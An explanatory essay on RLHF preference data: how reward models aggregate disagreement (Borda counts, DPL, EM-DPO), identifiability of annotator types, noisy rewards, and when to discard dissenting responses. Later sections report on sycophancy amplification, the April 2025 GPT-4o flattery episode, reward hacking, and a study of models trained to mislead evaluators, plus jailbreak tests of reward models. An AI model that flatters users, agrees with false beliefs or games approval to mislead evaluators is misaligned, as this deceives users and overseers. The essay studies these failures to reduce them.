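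Bridgers asked how anyone would know that the AI had learned such a notion and that its predictions were accurate. Testing this would require some form of human input. If the system passed, people could be less involved, though they would need to keep checking because values change and systems drift. She was wary of "AI paternalism", in which the AI supposedly knows best and ignores human disagreement, but accepted that safety might justify this in some settings. She also warned that a system able to predict human values perfectly could still learn to deceive, and might behave differently once deployed.

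Steiner has identified a real weakness in any appeal to careful reflection, including the definition of error as a response that the annotator would withdraw. If she would withdraw it after reading one essay but keep it after reading another, the definition doesn't settle whether it was an error. But anyone using his proposal would still have to decide which inconsistencies to smooth over and, at least occasionally, compare a predicted committee with a real one. Bridgers's question still stands despite his objections, but it doesn't require anyone to accept every response. In her example, the AI challenges people's answers and the people decide how to respond.

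### Presuming validity

Giving every response equal weight would reward carelessness. Someone who clicks at random through 1,000 pairs while a careful annotator judges 100 would get ten times the total weight. Equal weight would also help people who misreport their preferences in order to steer the result. Even a permissive project has to exclude some people, as Anthropic did when it banned a few crowdworkers.

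The arguments better support a weaker rule, which is to presume that a response is valid and override it only when there is evidence against it beyond its disagreement with the majority or the model. Such evidence exists if the response contradicts the user's stated request, if the annotator takes it back when she sees the pair again, or if the annotator has failed easy arithmetic questions. The rule would keep the choice of the reply about talking to the dog if the only evidence against it is the reward models' scores.

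The rule doesn't depend on most dissent being well founded. Suppose that overriding a well-founded response does k times as much harm as keeping an error, and let p be the probability that the response is an error. Overriding then does less expected harm than keeping it only if p is greater than k(1 − p), which means

p > k / (k + 1)

At k = 1 the threshold is 50%, and at k = 3 it is 75%. In the running example, with an assumed error rate of 20%, each response for the short reply had a 56% chance of being an error. A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad would override all thirty, but one who considers discarding a good reason even a third worse than keeping an error would keep them until there was other evidence that they were errors.

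There is a decent case for setting k above 1 in ordinary preference data. Random slips blur the difference between two scores but rarely reverse it, while discarding well-founded dissent can hide that some users need something else. The case is weaker for systematic errors, which add up instead of blurring the difference, and for replies about dangerous doses, where keeping a single type of error could hurt someone. A developer might reasonably set k below 1 there and override annotators' judgements on less evidence.

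Evidence about how an annotator worked can help, but it needs testing before anyone relies on it. De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who reread text tended to agree with others, while longer, looping reading paths were associated with disagreement. They suggest that such traces could help distinguish differences of opinion from low confidence or poor work. However, annotators who read less of a reply did not disagree more, so a developer who overrode everyone who skipped the ending would have had little evidence for doing so, even though the rule seems plausible.

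The presumption of validity covers sincerity and evidence. It doesn't determine who gets a vote, so the developer has to decide that before collecting the responses. If a panel has the authority to decide how an assistant handles political controversy, a member's vote still counts when there is evidence that she reasoned badly, though that evidence may justify giving her better information.

The same burden of proof applies to responses that agree with the majority, but in practice developers will tend to look for evidence against the thirty who chose the short reply, because disagreement is easy to notice. If length misled the other seventy, developers won't find out unless they also recheck some of the responses that looked fine.

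## What reward models learn when every response counts

A developer who keeps all 100 responses in the running example still has to turn them into one score for each reply. Training combines the responses by a rule that the developer usually hasn't chosen.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out that rule. In its model, a reply a has utility u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, anything that affects the annotator's response but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator picks the reply with the higher utility given her own z, and picks at random if they are equal. The share of responses for a over b is therefore the share of annotators for whom u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), plus half of any ties.

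The hidden context z can be a private reason, such as reading on a phone, which lowers the utility of detailed replies, or it can be an error. To represent random error, Siththaranjan and colleagues let z add a random amount to the true utility of each reply, so that the worse one sometimes looks better. z can just as easily represent a lasting bias towards long replies. Annotators in the model always choose the reply with the higher u, so u measures how good a reply seemed to the annotator when she answered, which may differ from how good it was.

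### Counting wins

An ordinary reward model, trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, ranks replies by their Borda count. This is the average probability that a reply beats one drawn at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The name comes from a voting rule that ranks candidates the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, assuming that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give any reply any score.

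The reason is that training stops when the pushes on each score cancel out. For reply a, this happens when

sum over all replies c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over all replies c of P(a chosen over c)

The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for a if a is compared once with every reply, and the right side is the number a gets on average. Every reply is compared with the same set, so a higher score means more predicted wins. The reply with the most wins on average must therefore have the highest score.

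If random error flips judgements at the same rate for every response, and that rate is below 0.5, all Borda counts move towards one half in the same proportion. The scores get closer together, but their order stays the same. Private context and systematic error can change the ranking because they change the win rates of particular responses.

The ranking can also differ from what most people want. One of the paper's proofs uses three options, here called K, L and M.

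| Reply | Utility | Average utility | Win rates | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 10 for 60% of annotators, 0 for the rest | 6 | 60% against L, 60% against M | 0.57 |
| L | 3 for 90% of annotators, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 40% against K, 90% against M | 0.60 |
| M | 2 for everyone | 2 | 40% against K, 10% against L | 0.33 |

K has the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. L still ranks first because it beats M so often. If the developer had left M out of the comparisons, K would have ranked first.

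In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that DPO has the same property. Relative to the starting model, it gives the largest increase in probability to the reply with the highest Borda count. To see how much the choice of alternatives matters, they took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much people liked each answer, and varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. The ranking changed for 306 questions, and the top answer changed for 136. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". With equal sampling, the Borda count put the third answer first, though none of the three political groups liked it best. Changing a fifth of the mix of alternatives produced a different winner. Even unlimited responses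 to the same mix of pairs would give the same ranking.

### The Pell Grant case

A company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers. One question is whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest a split of 80% to 20%. Suppose that the information costs each high-income student 1 unit of utility in wasted time and is worth 10 to each low-income student. Its average utility, compared with other content, is

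0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2

Showing the information does more good than harm overall, but it loses 80% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot leaves it out. Raising its value to low-income students from 10 to 1,000 would not change this, because each of them still contributes one win per comparison.

Suppose instead that all the customers have high incomes and 20% of them misclicked. The responses are the same, but the average utility is −1, so the chatbot is right to leave the information out.

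The Borda count has some merit even when annotators make no mistakes. It equals a reply's average percentile, which is the share of replies it beats for each annotator, averaged over annotators. Annotators with strong preferences therefore get no extra influence. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that this can be good or bad, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also requires comparing one student's 10 with another's 1, and it isn't obvious how to do that. But low-income students lose under the Borda count, which would surprise a company that wanted to help them and didn't know it had adopted this voting rule.

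### When the ranking matches average utility

The hidden context z can make a reply's utility u(a, z) differ from its average utility. If these differences are independent across replies and all follow the same distribution, the reward model's Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility. (The proof also needs a mild condition that excludes some unusual distributions.) Random misjudgements come close to meeting the main condition when people misjudge all replies to the same extent. Private context usually violates it because it affects some replies more than others. For example, reading on a phone matters a lot for long replies and hardly at all for short ones. A bias towards length also violates the condition because its effect depends on how long the reply is.

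The condition fails in one of the paper's experiments. The options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone gets utility a from option a. From 0.8 upwards, half of the annotators get 2a and the other half get nothing, so the average is still a and the best option is 1. The Borda count of an option just below 0.8 is about 0.9, while for option 1 it is 0.55. The trained reward model agreed closely with the Borda count, so its scores peaked just below 0.8, the point at which the options began to divide people.

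A better training method can't fix this in general. Suppose that a reply is worth 3 to half of the annotators and −1 to the other half, and the alternative is worth 0 to everyone. The average is 1, so the reply is better. If it is worth 1 and −3 instead, the average is −1, so the reply is worse. The annotators split 50/50 in both cases, so any method that uses only their comparisons must give the same answer in both. This proof assumes that each annotator always picks what seems better to her. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility to annotators who choose with some noise, provided that nobody records which comparisons came from the same person.

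Annotators can also gain from lying when responses are combined by Borda count. Suppose the developer in the running example also compares A and B with two useless replies, C and D, which everyone finds worse than both. A's Borda count is (0.5 + 0.7 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.80 and B's is 0.70. If the thirty who want B claim to prefer C and D to A, A's count falls to 0.65 and B comes first. The thirty would stand by these responses on reflection, so the responses aren't errors. Their aim isn't in the learner's data, which makes it a kind of private context, and a developer who treats every response as valid has to accept the result. Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory and don't claim to have observed annotators acting on it. Most annotators probably know too little about the training setup to try.

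### Scores with a spread

Instead of reducing disagreement to a single score, a reward model can output a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning (DPL) and propose two variants. The mean-and-variance model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply and treats its score as normally distributed. The loss for one response that chose a over b is

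−ln Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The categorical model outputs the probabilities of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a score drawn for a is higher than one drawn for b, with ties counted as half.

A single pair isn't enough to estimate the spread. To predict the 70% in the running example, the gap between the means must be about 0.52 times the combined spread (the square root in the formula), so a gap of 0.52 with a spread of 1 fits as well as a gap of 5.2 with a spread of 10. Results across several pairs provide the evidence. L beats M by 9 to 1 and K beats L by 1.5 to 1, so a model that gives each response a single score would predict that K beats M by 13.5 to 1, or 93% of the time. K actually beats M 60% of the time. DPL can explain this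 by giving K such a wide distribution that its opponent's quality hardly affects how often it wins. Unlike uncertainty due to limited data, this spread doesn't disappear as the dataset grows.

Both loss functions treat the two replies' scores as independent, even though the same annotator judges both. An annotator reading on a phone, for example, might mark down every long reply, which makes the scores of long replies correlated. According to MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people's preferences*, a team at MIT proved that comparisons of two options contain no information about such correlations, but that rankings of three options by many people do. The spread that DPL assigns to a reply therefore depends partly on an assumption of independence that its training data can't test.

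To summarize a whole dataset, the researchers use r², the share of the variation in scores that the text of the replies explains:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each reply's distribution)

The researchers tested DPL on HH-RLHF, where annotators had picked the more helpful reply in one part of the data and the less harmful reply in the other. Because the prompts revealed which part a comparison came from, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons by the opposite objective. The mean-and-variance model's r² was 0.89 on helpfulness labels, 0.77 on harmlessness labels and 0.53 on the mixture. The categorical model's values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on mixed data shows that DPL can detect hidden context, but a single r² value means little by itself, since the mean-and-variance model scored 0.53 on mixed data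 and the categorical model scored 0.53 on harmlessness labels alone.

The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. They collected 187 pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher. The risk-averse versions scored each reply by the 1st percentile of its distribution instead of the mean.

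| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance DPL, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical DPL | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical DPL, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

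DPL alone did worse than the single score. Risk aversion produced the improvement, reducing failures from 47 with the single-score model to 25 with the categorical one. A harmful reply that follows the user's request scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so it gets a wide distribution with a low bottom end. The experiment used a small model from 2023 and tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

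Risk aversion would not have helped in the Pell Grant case. The information has a 1st-percentile utility of −1, compared with 0 for other content, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out too. Risk aversion is sensible when some hidden contexts make a reply dangerous, but it makes things worse when the hidden context is that a few people badly need something.

### Separate scores for separate people

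Shirali and colleagues prove that a population made up of groups that each follow a different Bradley-Terry model doesn't itself follow the Bradley-Terry model. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between annotators and model "annotator misspecification" and find that it can produce badly adapted models. A natural response is to learn more than one set of scores.

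Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, assume a limited number of hidden annotator types and train one language model for each. Their method, EM-DPO, alternates between two steps, as the Dawid-Skene method does for error rates:

1. Estimate the probability that each annotator belongs to each type, based on how well that type's model predicts her responses.
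2. Retrain each type's model on all the responses, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose one type of annotator chooses the short reply 80% of the time, another type chooses it 20% of the time, and both are equally common. After an annotator chooses one short reply, there is an 80% chance that she belongs to the first type. If she chooses four short replies out of five, the odds rise to 4³ = 64 to 1, or about 98%. The method therefore works best when each annotator judges many pairs.

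Other methods score replies separately for each annotator. One of the personalized reward models that Liu and colleagues survey computes each score by multiplying a description of the annotator, a matrix shared by everyone, and the features of the reply. The matrix is low-rank, so it describes all the annotators' tastes with a few patterns. British annotators who reject replies about quarterbacks then get scores that favour soccer, instead of a low reliability rating.

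If the chatbot can't tell which type a user belongs to, the developer needs one policy for everyone. Chidambaram and colleagues choose the policy that minimizes the largest regret of any type. In the Pell Grant case, always showing the information gives high-income students a regret of 1, and never showing it gives low-income students a regret of 10, so always showing it is better. But the developer has to know the sizes 1 and 10 to make this choice, and can infer them from comparisons only by assuming that people choose less consistently when less is at stake.

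A method from Shirali and colleagues makes this dependence easy to see. Suppose that the students' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. High-income students, with a score gap of −1, choose the grant information 27% of the time, and low-income students choose it practically every time. The information wins 42% of all comparisons, so it still loses. Now form panels of four high-income students and one low-income student, and keep only the unanimous panels. The odds that such a panel favours the grant information are the product of the individual odds:

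e^(−1) × e^(−1) × e^(−1) × e^(−1) × e^10 = e^6

Unanimous panels favour the grant information by about 400 to 1, or e^6. The exponent is five times the average utility of 1.2, so the average can be recovered from these panels, but only one panel in 190 is unanimous. With more than three types, any DPO-style loss that is guaranteed to find the best policy for average utility must ignore every panel whose members disagree. When the researchers trained on consensus labels from three simulated types with different tastes in length, agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The researchers suggest that training a reward model for each type and averaging the scores may be more practical, since it uses all the data.

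The panels work because high-income students sometimes make mistakes, and how often they make them shows how little they mind the information. If the 27% each had a younger cousin who needed the grant, the same calculation would measure something else. So even the methods that give disagreement the most weight depend on an assumption about which responses are mistakes.

### When the data can identify the types

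Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, in general, one comparison per person isn't enough to identify the different types of annotator, however many people respond. If half of the annotators like long replies and the other half dislike them equally strongly, every comparison between a long reply and a short one splits 50/50, just as it would if nobody cared about length. In any larger group, two annotators with exactly opposite tastes have the same effect on the totals as two who choose at random.

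A choice among three replies can separate these cases. If people choose among a short, a medium and a long reply and nobody cares about length, a third choose each. If each step in length is worth 2 to half of the people and −2 to the other half, only 12% choose the medium reply and 44% choose each of the others. Chidambaram and colleagues show that one such choice per person can identify the whole distribution of tastes if scores are a weighted sum of known features and the options vary enough. Collecting these choices would take only a small change to an annotation form, but the result depends heavily on the assumption about scores. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011), in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices*, do not make that assumption, and find that choices from varying sets of options only narrow down how many people hold each ranking.

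For comparisons of two replies, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that a mixture of exactly two Bradley-Terry types is identifiable except in special cases that together have measure zero. One exception is two equal groups with opposite tastes. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes this "generic" identifiability from the strict kind, which allows no exceptions. The result also requires the developer to know that there are two types and the same replies to appear in enough comparisons. With four replies, there are six win rates but seven unknowns (three score gaps for each type and the relative size of the groups), so the data can't determine them all. Language datasets often compare just two replies to a prompt, so the model has to connect the pairs through shared features.

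*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) examines whether inconsistent choices come from error or from several preferences. It assumes a small number of preferences, each imperfectly pursued, and shows that minimizing both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices can recover how many preferences there are. A response that fits none of them counts as an error. This method would separate scattered errors from a need that many annotators share, but it would also count a widely shared mistake as a preference.

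Several responses from the same person provide information that anonymous data lack. If all 100 annotators in the running example had the same 70% chance of choosing A each time, 49% would choose it twice, compared with 70% if seventy of them always wanted A. Saravanan and colleagues prove that such repeats identify how much of the disagreement is stable. Shirali and colleagues show that linking just two responses by each annotator is enough to estimate how much score gaps vary between types and to partially correct DPO. With choices from several occasions, an analyst can also identify how each type randomizes when it has no clear favourite, according to *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026).

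### The same distribution from different causes

Suppose one of these methods works perfectly and estimates that a confident reply has a utility of 3 for 70% of annotators and −5 for the other 30%. The reply may suit most people's circumstances and harm the rest. Or it may be false and worth −5 to everyone, but only 30% of annotators noticed. Both cases produce the same judgements, so DPL gives the reply the same wide distribution of utilities.

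The average is 0.6 in both cases. In the first, this is the reply's average value to users, but in the second, the reply's real value is −5. Even a method that got around the impossibility theorem and recovered average utility exactly would recommend the false reply over one worth 0, because u measures how good replies seemed. The model uses z for both private context and error. A developer should average over private context or, better, find out its value for each user, but should remove error.

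The r² figures have the same limitation. HH-RLHF's harmlessness labels had a lower r² than its helpfulness labels, which could mean that annotators differ more in what they consider harmful, or that they make more mistakes about it. The researchers could explain the further drop on mixed data only because they had mixed the objectives themselves. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits an uncertainty scale to preference data but doesn't treat it as a measure of annotation noise, since disagreement can be legitimate. It also finds that variation in reply length can affect the fitted scale even when preference strength stays the same.

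Knowing the types doesn't help either. Dana, who reads on her phone, and Hugo, who overrates short replies, could make the same choices and end up in the same type. An assistant personalized for that type would serve Dana well but keep giving Hugo replies that he would reject on reflection.

In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk about DPL, Hadfield-Menell (2023) describes detecting hidden context as the method's main use. A high variance is a sign that developers should look at their data more carefully and try to record more of that context. For HH-RLHF, one extra field for the annotator's instructions would be enough. A field for the device would explain Dana's choices, but nobody would think to add one for Hugo's bias, and Hugo couldn't report it anyway.

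## What optimization does with each kind of mistake

A reward model's scores affect users only after the developer trains a language model to produce high-scoring replies. This training can turn a slight bias in the scores into a large change in the language model's behaviour.

Suppose a chatbot's users sometimes have a fact wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the chatbot agrees with the mistake 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise. If 55% of annotators prefer the agreeing reply, that reply's score is 0.2 higher. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 0.1 the factor is e², or about 7.4, and the chatbot ends up agreeing 65% of the time. At β = 0.05 it agrees 93% of the time.

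Suppose instead that every annotator wanted the correction, but 45% of their responses were flipped at random. The gap is again 0.2, this time in favour of correcting. Training at β = 0.1 improves the chatbot despite the very noisy annotation, raising the share of corrections from 80% to 97%.

| Case | What the scores learn | What stronger optimization does |
|---|---|---|
| Random error kept | A smaller gap with the same sign | Moves towards the better reply, but more slowly |
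| Systematic error kept | A bonus for whatever misleads annotators | Produces more of it |
| Private context kept | A mixture of different people's needs | Settles on one default for everyone |
| Private context removed as error | The needs of the remaining annotators | Settles on their default, which may be the wrong one |

### Why random error slows learning

Random flips at any rate ε below 0.5 preserve the majority but shrink its lead to 1 − 2ε of its true size, so the developer needs more data to measure the lead.

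Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a similar result for reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. The model writes several answers to a question, the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. Let FP be the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer and FN the probability that it fails a right one. Right answers then earn 1 − FN on average and wrong answers earn FP. The difference is

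J = 1 − FP − FN

which is 1 − 2ε if both kinds of mistake are equally common. In the simplest version of their model, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η (J/s) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can be negative, so its sign alone decides whether wrong answers die out or take over. At J = 0.5, which corresponds to flipping a quarter of the rewards, training takes roughly twice as many steps. The formula also shows that nothing happens at p = 1, because a model that never produces a right answer gives training nothing to reinforce.

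Rad and colleagues tested this by corrupting the rewards of a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, as it learned to write Python. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

Training can help on average and still reward real mistakes on some tasks. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied weak test suites instead of artificial flips, and found that they did not amplify wrong programs overall. But in one run, close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to real bugs, and these were concentrated on tasks that the researchers could predict in advance.

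### When the same mistake comes back

Rad and colleagues model a checker that may err one time and not the next. But a wrong entry in an answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time the model produces it and never rewards the right one. J for that question is therefore zero or negative, even if 90% of the key is correct.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much such errors reduce accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on problems whose recorded answers were all wrong answers the model had given earlier. Compared with the same model trained on correct answers, its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. When the recorded answers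 were random numbers instead, accuracy fell below its level before training.

The damage grew with the share of wrong answers, from a loss of 1.5% when a tenth were wrong to 9.8% when all were. The model trained on wrong answers collected 149% more reward than the one trained on correct answers, because the wrong answers were ones it already tended to give. A developer who watched only the reward curve would have mistaken this for an improvement.

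The same pattern appeared with human errors. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found mistakes in 372 of them. Across five larger models, training on the original examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. A method designed for noisy rewards didn't reliably help. In the mathematics experiments, it failed even when given the true error rate, perhaps because it assumes that errors occur independently.

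This is consistent with the result about random flips. Slips in preference data are also permanent once recorded, but a reward model gives similar pairs similar scores, so slips in opposite directions largely cancel. Wrong answers to separate mathematics problems are much less likely to cancel. In preference data, the errors to worry about are those that go in the same direction on many pairs.

### What annotators overlook

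Confident writing leads annotators to make errors of this kind. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers marked factual errors in replies from several language models. The researchers had told the models to write either assertively or cautiously, in instructions the crowdworkers could not see. They also checked a sample of 300 replies themselves. The experiment is still relevant although the models are long obsolete, because it studied the readers.

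| Hidden instruction | Replies with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |

The crowdworkers thought the assertive replies were the most accurate, although the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers' figures are based on only a few dozen replies per instruction, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. The difference between the two groups is much larger. Crowdworkers reported errors in assertive replies about a tenth as often as the researchers did, even though the form asked crowdworkers to check facts online. Ratings of overall quality also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68).

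Adding annotators or checking their agreement would not help much, as with any shared error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same point about biases that come from shared working conditions.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace such a bias from the comparisons to the trained model. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that training increases a behaviour exactly when the behaviour correlates positively with e^(r/β) among the starting model's replies. Under light optimization, sycophancy therefore increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than correcting ones, while under heavy optimization a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can be enough. The effect almost vanishes when the starting model is already nearly certain to agree or to correct.

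To see how often real reward models have this tilt, the researchers took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then generated several ordinary replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Optimizing harder, by choosing from more replies, produced more agreement with the wrong guess on the tilted prompts and more corrections on the others.

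Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem of shared false beliefs is worst when annotators judge replies to prompts they wrote themselves. But these annotators also know the most about what they need.

The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the score of replies that agree with a user's false belief. Like the adjustments for cognitive bias, it needs information beyond the preference data to identify the mistake.

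### Does approval training make wrong answers more convincing?

If annotators miss certain errors, a model might learn to make those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by training a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers. Thirty-five human evaluators then had three minutes per question to decide which of two answers was correct, with the story in front of them.

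With a reward model trained on judgements of such arguments, approval rose by 6.0 points, while correctness barely changed. Evaluators accepted the model's wrong answers 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. With a reward model trained on general chat preferences, that rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a programming task that rewarded passing the two simplest tests, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

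Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found in the code that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The model in training saw such a short extract that about 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from it. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could mainly learn to be persuasive.

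The critics repeated the general chat preferences setup, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward hacking didn't return. Missing stories therefore explain the failure to learn, but something else in the original setup contributed to the hacking.

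Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study or rerun the other two setups, and they don't dispute that optimizing for approval creates an incentive to mislead. But their criticism makes the 24-point increase a poor guide to what happens in a well-built pipeline. The experiment is better evidence of what optimization does when the reward model has no access to the facts that make an answer right.

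### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI thought they had probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish a measurement of how much each change contributed, so we can't conclude from this episode that user ratings alone caused the sycophancy.

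Before launch, OpenAI tested the update with a small number of users, and the results looked good. These tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in such tests. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

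Not every thumbs-up for a flattering reply was an error. Someone who has had a terrible day may want comfort rather than criticism, and the rating doesn't record that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This is close to defining an error as a rating the user would withdraw on reflection, although a user can stay satisfied with a false belief for years.

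### Mistaking a reason for an error

Developers can also make the opposite mistake, even in mathematics. Zhu and Kang began with a published dataset of supposedly wrong answers. Eight of the first 20 they checked were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and sometimes the checking program failed to recognize the same answer in another format. They eventually removed 16.4% of the dataset for these reasons. Earlier researchers had used the dataset to argue that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, and Zhu and Kang attribute that result mainly to the right answers mixed in.

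Removing valid responses from preference data can introduce a systematic error where there was none and reverse what the system learns. Suppose 100 annotators judge replies to requests for directions, and 55 of them prefer the short reply because they are out on the street with a phone. The detailed reply wins on most other topics, so a filter marks many of the 55 as suspicious and removes 20, which leaves the detailed reply ahead by 45 to 35. At β = 0.1, training on all the responses would have multiplied the odds of the short reply by 7.4, but training on the filtered responses multiplies the odds of the detailed reply by about 12.

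Keeping valid responses avoids this, but it doesn't give everyone what they need. Return to the running example, where thirty of the 100 annotators are reading on a phone in a hurry, and add a reply of medium length. Suppose the replies have these values out of ten:

| Reply | Ordinary reader (70%) | Hurried phone reader (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 2 | 7.6 |
| Medium | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
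| Short | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |

A system that can't tell the readers apart does best by giving everyone the medium reply, although it is nobody's favourite. Ordinary comparison training won't find this reply, because the detailed reply wins 70% of comparisons with each of the others and so has the highest Borda count. Ratings out of ten would show that the medium reply is the best compromise. If the developer removed the thirty responses first, the detailed reply would look best under either method, and the remaining data would not show that it scores only 2 for a phone reader.

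If the system's input shows whether the user is on a phone and in a hurry, it can give each reader a reply worth 10. That context has to be in the input both in training and in use. A model trained without a field for the device won't have learned to use one, and a model trained with the field falls back on a default when it is blank. In the rerun by Chandna and colleagues, the newer model learned little without the full stories, which gives some idea of how much an input can matter.

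When the context isn't visible, the system can ask about it. In the example, asking "Do you want the short version?" leads to a reply worth 10, minus a penalty for the interruption. This beats the medium reply if the penalty is less than 2. If only 5% of readers were on a phone, always giving the detailed reply would average 9.6, so asking would be worthwhile only if the penalty were less than 0.4. Questions make sense when needs differ widely, the stakes are high, or the answer will apply to many later requests. OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't capture every preference among 500 million weekly users, and pointed to custom instructions and a planned choice of personalities, which let a user state a preference once.

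Asking doesn't cure systematic error. A user who finds a confident false answer convincing will ask for more of the same.

### When to keep a dissenting response

Let q be the probability that a dissenting response reflects private context, D the cost of discarding a response that had a reason, and K the cost of keeping an error. Keep the response if

q × D > (1 − q) × K

This is the earlier threshold for overriding a response, with k = D/K, written so that both costs are visible.

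The thirty responses for the short reply fit two values of q equally well. q is 0.75 if a quarter of the annotators had private context and everyone erred 10% of the time, and 0.25 if a tenth had private context and everyone erred 25% of the time. But the developer may not need to know which value is right.

| What the replies are about | D | K | If q = 0.25 | If q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions, where the short reply just has less detail | 5 | 1 | Keep (1.25 > 0.75) | Keep (3.75 > 0.25) |
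| A rental contract, where the short reply omits some exceptions | 1 | 1 | Discard (0.25 < 0.75) | Keep (0.75 > 0.25) |
| A medicine, where the short reply omits the maximum dose | 1 | 20 | Discard (0.25 < 15) | Discard (0.75 < 5) |

The values of D and K are invented, but the boundaries follow from the two values of q. For both values of q, the developer should keep the responses if D is more than three times K and discard them if D is less than a third of K. The choice depends on q only between these boundaries.

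K depends on what the developer does next, because a shared error does more harm as optimization increases. The rule also treats responses one at a time, but thirty errors in the same direction can reverse a preference that one error would hardly affect. A developer who suspects that errors share a cause should estimate D and K for all the affected responses together.

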